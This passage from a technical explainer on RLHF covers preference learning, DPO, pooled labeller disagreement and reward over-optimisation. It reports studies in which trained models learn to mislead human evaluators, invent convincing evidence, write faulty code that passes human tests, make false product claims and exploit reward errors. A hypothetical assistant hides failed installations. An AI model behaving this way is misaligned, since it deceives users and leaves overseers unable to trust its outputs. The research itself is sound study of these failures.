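| Wrong answers that labellers approve | 10% | 100% |

The model has improved and the labellers are as careful as before, but they now miss every error. A developer who measured their reliability before training would greatly overestimate their reliability afterwards. If the convincing wrong answers also score slightly higher than the correct ones, further training can replace the correct answers with convincing wrong ones too.

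Training can also make labellers' beliefs out of date. Labellers may have good reason to think that half of the logs that don't mention CUDA hide a failure. But once training has produced an assistant that always tries CUDA and hides errors, every such log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues note that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would judge its average value correctly, but real labellers would have to notice that the policy had changed.

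### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training has this effect on people. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both had about 7 billion parameters.

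For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of the same task and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgements. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

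| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra approval was unearned. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in accuracy can't explain the increase.

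Less effort doesn't explain the results either. Evaluators used the full 3 minutes for questions both before and after RLHF, and for programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it. The trained model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

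When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The evaluators could see the complete passage or program, so full access is not enough if people don't have time to check the output.

The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time or skill might have done better. The programming result is weaker evidence about learned reward models, because a fixed rule provided the reward. That rule agreed with evaluators almost as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

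### Judging after the consequences

Another approach is to ask for feedback after people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call ordinary feedback "foresight", because people predict whether advice will help them. A chatbot can influence that prediction by making false promises. In their alternative, hindsight feedback, the labeller sees a simulated outcome before judging the advice.

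Their main experiment simulated an online shop. The chatbot could see the details of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the customer and provided the training labels.

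With immediate feedback, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their true score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the required 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and the true score both rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, half with each version. Participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

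| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Judging by the first ratings alone, a developer would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

Hindsight works here because the chatbot's claims can affect what the customer buys but not what the product turns out to be. Even an inaccurate simulator doesn't reward false promises if its outcomes don't depend on what the chatbot said. Its errors can still distort the reward, however.

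The shop was an easy case because one fact about the product settled whether the purchase was a mistake. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. Hindsight also has to let the labeller distinguish between the cases that looked the same. A labeller who learned that CUDA doesn't run still wouldn't know whether the assistant had hidden a failed installation or never tried to install it.

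## Labellers who disagree with one another

The IRL theorems concern one person with one reward function, whereas RLHF developers fit a single reward model to comparisons from many labellers. Even if every labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pooled answers usually don't, because the labellers want different things. The learner then returns the reward function that best fits the pooled answers, and this function depends on which pairs the labellers saw.

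Skalse and Abate's framework does not fully cover labellers who disagree, because it assumes the data come from one true reward R⋆. A group has no R⋆ until someone decides how to combine its members' preferences. Most of the research below uses the average reward across people, but two groups with the same average can still answer differently.

### When no single reward fits

Suppose three equal groups of labellers rank three responses. The first group's order is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, so the image condition fails. If each group's rewards are equally spaced and labellers make mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model describes, the two-thirds majorities move closer to a half, but the cycle remains.

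| Pairs that labellers compare | Learned rewards for A, B, C | Learned order |
|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0, 0, 0 | Tie |
| All three, but C–A half as often | 0.34, 0.17, 0 | A, B, C |
| A–B and B–C only | 1.39, 0.69, 0 | A, B, C |
| B–C and C–A only | 0, 1.39, 0.69 | B, C, A |

The winner changes even though the labellers and their opinions stay the same. In the last two rows, the learned rewards also match the data perfectly, so the developer would see no sign of a problem in the dataset.

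The disagreement would be even harder to detect with IRL. If three flatmates share the heater, their pooled record of switching it on and off still fits a single imaginary Boltzmann-rational flatmate, as almost any behaviour would. With comparisons, a developer can at least find the cycle by collecting labels for all three pairs.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. They prove that if labellers compare all pairs equally often, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the alternatives (Theorem 3.1). Similarly, in an election under the Borda rule, a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks them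 above a rival.

The proof, like the earlier argument about noise curves, uses the fact that predicted wins equal observed wins at the best fit. If B had more observed wins than A but no higher score, the model would predict no more wins for B than for A, which contradicts that equality.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. Labellers here always choose the response that is worth more to them.

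| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of labellers | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Learned reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. B still gets the highest learned reward because labellers prefer it to C so often. Voting theorists call an option that a majority prefers to each alternative a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose it among the known weaknesses that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

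Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but in RLHF the list is whatever responses the developer generated, so weak responses like C can determine which of two good ones ranks first.

Labellers can exploit the rule too. If a third of A's supporters falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 55% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which is well known in Borda elections.

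The learned order matches the order of average values if people's disagreements behave like random noise with the same distribution for every response (Theorem 3.2). The two orders can differ when some responses are more controversial than others. In the paper's main example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. Suppose information about grants for low-income students is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Counting strong preferences more heavily would fix this case, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

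### One reward model for two sets of instructions

Hidden context can also come from the labellers' instructions. In HH-RLHF, labellers judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B on each kind of label separately and on both together, then tested the models on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

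They also tested their own method, distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of values for each response instead of a single score. The "cautious" version scores each response by the bottom 1% of that range.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
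| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model detected the conflict without being given the instruction behind each label. It could use the text to explain 63% of the variation in value for helpfulness labels alone and 53% for harmlessness labels alone, but only 41% for the mixture.

The experiment exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. In the original data, the reward model could predict the instruction from the prompt, which they wanted to prevent. They also tested only the reward models, without training a chatbot on them.

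Caution helps here because harmful responses are the controversial ones, but it would not help the students who need grants. Even if the model estimated the range correctly, the low end for an answer that mentions grants would be −1, so a cautious chatbot would still not mention them.

### How much average value pooling can cost

When labellers make no mistakes, their votes may not show which of two responses is better on average. Suppose half of labellers gain 3 from getting B instead of A, and the other half lose 1, so B is better by 1 on average. If instead half gain 1 and half lose 3, A is better by 1. The vote is evenly split in both cases. As with a single labeller, mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model help to distinguish the cases, because B would then win 61% of comparisons in the first and 39% in the second.

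Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that even these mistakes don't reveal enough. They assume that each labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β but their own values between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the policy it produces. A method with a distortion of 2 can lose half of the achievable value.

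If each labeller makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

F = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many labellers there are (Theorem 3). Gölz and colleagues suggest β = 4.6, at which a labeller prefers a worthless response to a perfect one 1% of the time. F is then 2.34.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose 2% of labellers value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 98% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.0087. With β = 4.6, A wins 50% of its comparisons with any other response, so it looks no better than the others, even though its average value is 0.02 and theirs is only 0.0085. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out for strong preferences. Each labeller who prefers A cares over 100 times as much as each of the others, but has only about 50 times as much effect on the vote.

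The paper compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which has no reward function. Nash learning looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other allowed policy.

| Setting | Distortion of RLHF | Distortion of Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on KL divergence | At most F², or 5.5 for β = 4.6 | F, or 2.34 |
| Capped KL divergence | Can grow exponentially with β | F |
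| Capped, with the two responses in a pair chosen together | No upper limit | F |

RLHF does much worse under a cap because its rewards may be least accurate for the responses that the policy can reach. The following numbers are adapted from the construction behind the exponential result (Theorem 6).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 96% of labellers | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
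| Average value | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Win rate against C (β = 4.6) | 4.6% | 4.9% | |

If almost all comparisons involve C, the learner gives B a slightly higher reward than A, even though labellers prefer A to B 70% of the time when they see that pair. This matters only if the policy cannot choose C. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. A cap on KL divergence then effectively limits the policy to A and B, and it moves almost entirely to B, which is worth a fifth as much as A.

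This worst case requires labellers to keep comparing a response that the starting model almost never writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion is when the compared responses come from the starting model, which is closer to ordinary practice. They also analyse one prompt at a time, so they don't consider how a reward model generalises.

### Whether comparisons can reveal the groups

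Anonymous comparisons don't, in general, let a developer separate the groups before deciding how to combine them. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so the comparisons can't be used to tell the populations apart, although everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second.

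Raheja and Pochhi credit Qin and colleagues with the general result that pairwise preferences cannot identify types of labeller and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Linking one person's answers can supply part of such a ranking. For example, somebody who prefers A to B and B to C can belong only to the first population. Gölz and colleagues note that a method using several answers from each labeller might beat their lower limit, though RLHF and Nash learning cannot.

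### A second restriction in DPO

DPO's result can depend on which pairs of responses are compared, even when all labellers agree. Because DPO has no separate reward model, it can only express rewards that correspond to some policy the language model can represent. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so there are many reward functions it cannot express.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO finds the closest reward it can express, weighting each pair by how often labellers compared it (Proposition 1). If DPO can express the true reward, it finds that reward whatever the weights. Otherwise, the reward it finds depends on the weights.

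In their example, three responses, A, B and C, start out equally likely. The model has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making A more likely always makes B less likely. Suppose λ = 1 and almost all of the labellers' comparisons are between A and C. They prefer A, so DPO raises θ to about 1.

| | True reward | Before training | After DPO | After RLHF with the true reward |
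|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| B | 3 | 33% | 9% | 67% |
| C | 1 | 33% | 24% | 24% |
| Average reward | | 2 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than it was before training. RLHF does well with the same one-parameter policy because its reward model can represent all three rewards separately. DPO would also have favoured B if labellers had compared every pair equally often. The labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so neither noise nor scarce data causes the failure.

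Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the score of each response during training. A penalty keeps these corrections from changing which policy RLHF would choose. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The gain is consistent with the theory, but the corrections might also have helped by absorbing noisy labels. AuxDPO needs two extra variables for every comparison, and its guarantee holds only when a strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model.

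### When DPO and RLHF agree

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different condition. It claims that the two methods have equivalent objectives only if, in every pair, the policy RLHF would produce gives a higher probability to the response the labellers prefer. This condition can fail when the starting model gives the worse response a much higher probability.

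Suppose the starting model gives the better of two responses 5% of the time, the reward gap is 1 and λ = 1. RLHF adds 1 to the log-odds, which raises the share to 13%, so the policy still usually gives the worse response. With unlimited Bradley–Terry labels and a fully flexible policy, the DPO loss is also lowest at 13%. The two methods therefore agree even though this case violates the condition, as Gopalan and colleagues' Proposition 1 implies.

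The condition is more useful as a warning about both methods, because either one can improve on its starting model and still favour the response people like less. Yang and colleagues add a constraint to prevent this. The two methods can also produce different results if labellers judge each pair only once. Each pair then has a single recorded winner, so nothing makes DPO stop at 13%.

*The Deterministic Horizon* claims that RLHF has another advantage when a small share γ of labels is random, because its error is proportional to γ² while DPO's is proportional to γ. This result assumes that the reward model could represent a reward within about γ² of the true one, but that doesn't mean training will find it. A reward model fitted to the same labels with the same Bradley–Terry loss would learn the same error as a flexible DPO policy.

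### Alternatives to one pooled reward

The most direct remedy is to give the reward model the missing context. For example, a chatbot that knows a student's family income can mention grants if the student needs them. Other methods infer a user's type from past choices, or sort labellers into groups and fit a reward model to each group. These methods generally need several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them, and a new user has no history. A reward model fitted to one person may also give high scores to answers that confirm that person's mistakes.

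When several groups must share one policy, the developer still has to combine their rewards. One proposal is to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. But comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, and with separate reward models, each group has its own constant. In the grant example, mentioning grants gives low-income students a reward of 10 and the others −1, while leaving grants out gives everyone 0. Under this proposal, the policy therefore leaves them out. If we subtract 20 from the low-income students' rewards for both responses, their comparisons stay the same, but the policy now mentions grants.

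Averaging the groups' rewards avoids this problem because the constants cancel. The average is still sensitive to β, because a group that makes fewer mistakes gets larger learned rewards and so has more influence, even if its members care no more than anyone else.

Rankings of three or more responses can help to identify the groups of labellers. The usual model for these rankings, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry by assuming that a labeller picks the best response with Boltzmann noise, then the best of those left, and so on. Ranking takes more of each labeller's time and adds its own assumption about noise. It also doesn't determine how much weight each group should get.

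Nash learning doesn't need a single reward, and it avoids most of the dependence on how often each pair is sampled, because it uses each pair's win rate rather than a total across pairs. In the three-way cycle, it chooses A, B and C a third of the time each. Showing one pair less often doesn't change this, as long as labellers judge it often enough to measure the win rate. If they never see the pair, the developer has to predict its win rate.

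In exchange, the developer has to model preferences between pairs of responses and solve a game in which the policy competes against alternatives. The resulting policy also follows the majority. In the Borda example, Nash learning would choose A, because the majority favours the response with the highest average value. With decisive labellers, it would still leave out the grants, because 80% of students prefer an answer without them.

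## From a slightly wrong reward to a badly wrong policy

Most of the theorems so far limit the error in the learned reward. But people use a policy trained to score well on that reward, and training can turn a small error into a large loss. Whether it does depends on how we measure the error. A small STARC distance limits the regret of a policy that maximises the learned reward, up to a constant that depends on the environment, but a small average error on the comparison data does not.

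### A rare answer that the reward model overrates

Suppose a starting model answers a prompt with A (true reward 1) 50% of the time, B (true reward 0) 49.9% of the time, and C (true reward −9) 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 8.

If labellers compare pairs of the starting model's answers, C appears in 0.2% of the pairs, and the reward model ranks all the other pairs correctly. Its average error over the starting model's answers is 0.017, on a scale where the best and worst answers differ by 10. But the STARC distance is 0.99, because STARC gives C as much weight as A and B. The table shows what happens when the developer trains on this reward with weaker and weaker KL penalties.

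| KL weight λ | How often the policy gives C | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.25% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.64% | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 62% | 5.21 | −5.26 |

The learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

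The same error could come from scarce data, if C appeared too rarely in the data for the reward model to learn its value, or from a wrong model of human judgement, if labellers misjudge C every time they see it. Both causes do the same damage but need different remedies.

A similar failure is possible whenever a developer knows only the average error. Suppose this error is below 0.1% of the range of true rewards, and some bad answer makes up less than 0.1% of the data. A reward model could score that answer just above the best one, be right about everything else, and stay within the limit. A policy that maximises this reward would always give the bad answer. Choosing the data more carefully can't prevent this if there are more than 1,000 bad answers, because they can't each make up 0.1% of the data, and a language model can write far more than 1,000 bad answers.

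A smaller error does help if the data include every possible answer. If the rarest answer makes up a share q of the data, and the average error is a share ε of the reward range, the regret is at most ε/q of that range. To guarantee regret below 10% of the range, the average error must be below 0.01% when q is one in a thousand, and below one part in ten billion when q is one in a billion. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) is about this gap between low training error and low regret.

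### A reward used in another environment

IRL has a related problem when a developer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another, for instance after moving a robot from a simulator to a real building. Some data, such as a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour, stay the same when reward is shifted among an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities differ at all between the two environments, such data do not constrain its expected reward in the new one, even if the human model is correct and the data are unlimited (Theorem 4.2).

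Suppose the heater lights half the time, and the true reward is 1 when it lights and 0 when it doesn't. A learned reward of −52 when it lights and 53 when it doesn't has the same average, 0.5, so it leads to the same behaviour. If a repair raises the chance of lighting to 60%, trying to light the heater is worth 0.6 under the true reward but −10 under the learned one. Other learned rewards could give any value in place of −10, because the old and new averages give two equations for two unknown rewards. The more similar the two environments are, the more extreme the rewards must be to produce the same error. If the chance rose only to 51%, reaching −10 would take rewards of −524.5 and 525.5, so limiting the size of rewards would also limit the error.

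The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state, because otherwise there is nothing to redistribute. Skalse and colleagues point out that restricting rewards to the current state and action usually doesn't limit someone designing a task, because they can add states that record what happened. But using such a reward to model a person assumes that the person doesn't care how an action turns out.

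A single answer has no next state, so Theorem 4.2 does not carry over to ordinary RLHF. The closest counterpart in RLHF involves text that labellers never compared. Comparisons leave its reward undetermined, just as comparisons of trajectories leave the rewards of unreachable transitions undetermined. Those undetermined rewards are harmless while the transitions stay unreachable, but a trained policy can write answers that nobody compared.

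Skalse and colleagues also note that when a reward learned in one environment is used in another with very different reachable states, its values there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies. Much the same is true when a reward model scores unfamiliar text.

### Why the true reward rises first

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The possible policies then fill a shape with flat sides, and expected reward is a linear function over that shape. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the learned reward fastest until it hits a side, then slides it along that side.

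Answers A, B and C to the earlier prompt are worth 2, 1 and 0. Because labellers prefer longer answers, the learner infers rewards of 2, 2.5 and 0. Training starts from a policy that gives each answer equally often.

| Stage of training | A | B | C | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.5 | 1 |
| C disappears | 44% | 56% | 0% | 2.28 | 1.44 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.5 | 1 |

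At first, training replaces C with A and B, which are both better. Once C is gone, training can raise the learned reward only by replacing A with B, which erases all the gains.

Karwowski and colleagues trained policies on incorrect rewards in many small simulated environments. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The fall was less likely when the incorrect reward was closer to the true one. They made the incorrect rewards by mixing the true reward with a second random reward, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often this happens with reward models fitted to human feedback.

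Optimizing a wrong reward does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score can't make best-of-N sampling worse. It also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the error favours the answers that training makes more common.

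### What the KL penalty protects against

The KL penalty for making a rare answer common grows slowly as the answer gets rarer. With weight λ, an answer with starting share q becomes about as common as all the others together if the reward model scores it λ · log(1/q) above them. With λ = 1, that takes 6.9 points for a one-in-a-thousand answer and 13.8 points for a one-in-a-million answer. The error required is twice as large for the rarer answer, but it has only a thousandth of the weight in the average over the data. So even under a KL penalty, a small average error does not guarantee a good policy.

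The penalty protects against very rare bad answers if scores are bounded. Suppose no answer scores more than 8 points above the rest. With λ = 1, a group of bad answers stays rare if its combined starting share is far below e^(−8), or about 0.03%.

This protection disappears if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet earn no more true reward than that model.

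For example, suppose the chance that an answer's score exceeds t is 1/t². Then one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. A policy that gives such answers 0.1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.01. It can gain as much with a divergence of 0.00015 by using answers that score above 1,000,000. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.01 could raise the average by at most 0.14.

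Kwa and colleagues also show that weakening the penalty makes the policy's true reward grow without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. But independence is a strong assumption that they think fails in practice. It also fails in the example with the overrated answer. Training goes wrong there because the worst answer has the largest error, not because of extreme values, since no score exceeds 8.

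To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones. The larger, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from a Llama model, and the distribution of scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the reward. These results suggest light tails, though the scores do not measure the errors directly, and newer reward models may differ. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

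The KL penalty still helps in practice. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares it with an alternative that rewards varied output without tying the policy to its starting model. On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the alternative quickly over-optimised at learning rates above 10⁻⁷, whereas training with the KL penalty stayed stable at 10⁻⁶.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers can't observe a person's true reward directly, so they often use a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They train smaller reward models on its choices and treat its scores as the truth. In an early study of this kind, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. The decline was milder with larger reward models and more data, but they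 found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

largest gain in true reward ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula comes from a model in which training picks the best of many candidates with normally distributed rewards, and the best of n such candidates improves only with √log n. It also suggests how far to train. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3, and going much further risks over-optimisation.

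They tested the effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increased √log M by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, trained on error-free labels, the √log M formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57% for a formula linear in M. Plain log M did almost as well as the square root, at 99.0%. Tests on the two larger models favoured the square root when the labels had no errors.

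These labels either matched the gold scores exactly or had Bradley–Terry noise, so the assumed model of the human was correct. The experiment measures the effect of limited data and small networks, not biased labels.

DPO and related methods skip the separate reward model but still over-optimise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they also get worse at higher KL divergences, even before the first pass through the data is complete.

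### Fresh comparisons

A developer can ask labellers to compare the current policy's answers, then retrain the reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds, using a gold reward model instead of human labellers and adding comparisons for 1,000 prompts each round.

In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. At that divergence, a policy could always give a kind of answer that the starting model gives once in 10^87 attempts, so comparisons of the starting model's answers would never include it.

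The best method kept all earlier comparisons and restarted the policy from the original model each round. By the fourth round, its gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Improvements slowed after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

Collecting new comparisons mainly fixes errors caused by scarce data. If the reward model overrated C because it had rarely seen it, the new labels will correct the error, since C now makes up 62% of the policy's answers. But if C fools labellers, the new labels will repeat the error, and labellers who favour longer answers will still prefer B to A 62% of the time. The new labels may even be worse than the old ones if training has made the policy better at misleading people, as it did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

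A partial exception arises when no reward function fits all the comparisons, because the learned reward then depends on which pairs labellers saw. In that case, new pairs improve the fit for the policy's current answers, even though the model of human choices is still wrong.

### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and lower an answer's score when the models give it different scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this works well without new labels.

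Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common ways of combining the scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

pessimistic reward = −λ · log E[exp(−r / λ)]

E is the average over the reward models, and λ is the KL weight. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, but the formula gives 0.43 with λ = 1 and −0.60 with λ = 0.25. The result approaches the mean as λ grows and the lowest score as λ shrinks.

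The result is only as reliable as the estimate of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

A more basic problem is that all the models in an ensemble can make similar mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this sometimes happened, so ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but did not eliminate it. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning.

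We should expect reward models to make the same mistakes when the human model is wrong. With enough data, every reward model in the length example learns rewards of 2, 2.5 and 0. Because they agree, the formula subtracts nothing. The pessimistic learner that Zhu and colleagues study has the same limitation.

### Knowing when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. The developer needs an upper limit on the angle between the learned and true rewards, after removing differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies. This angle and the STARC distance can each be calculated from the other. In the length example, the angle is about 41° and the distance is 0.35. Training stops once the learned reward's rate of increase per unit of change in the policy is less than sin(angle) times the steepest possible rate.

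For an angle of 41°, the threshold is 65% of that rate. Once the policy stops giving C, replacing A with B raises the learned reward at only 19% of that rate, so the rule stops training there, at a true reward of 1.44. This is the highest true reward on the path, though always giving A would yield 2. In simulations, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

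Unlike an ensemble, this rule can protect against a wrong human model, but only if the limit on the angle includes the error that model causes. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a developer might estimate the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data. With unlimited comparisons, this estimate could shrink to zero even though the labellers' preference for length had not changed. The rule would then never stop training, and the policy would always give B.

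They also suggest estimating the angle with a more expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. A developer could use the same measure to see directly when quality peaks, as Aouad and colleagues did with their gold model. Ratings from the original labellers would not work, because in the length example those ratings keep rising until the policy gives only B. The ratings have to come from people without that bias. If the original labellers can't check the answers, the new raters also need more time or knowledge of how things turned out.
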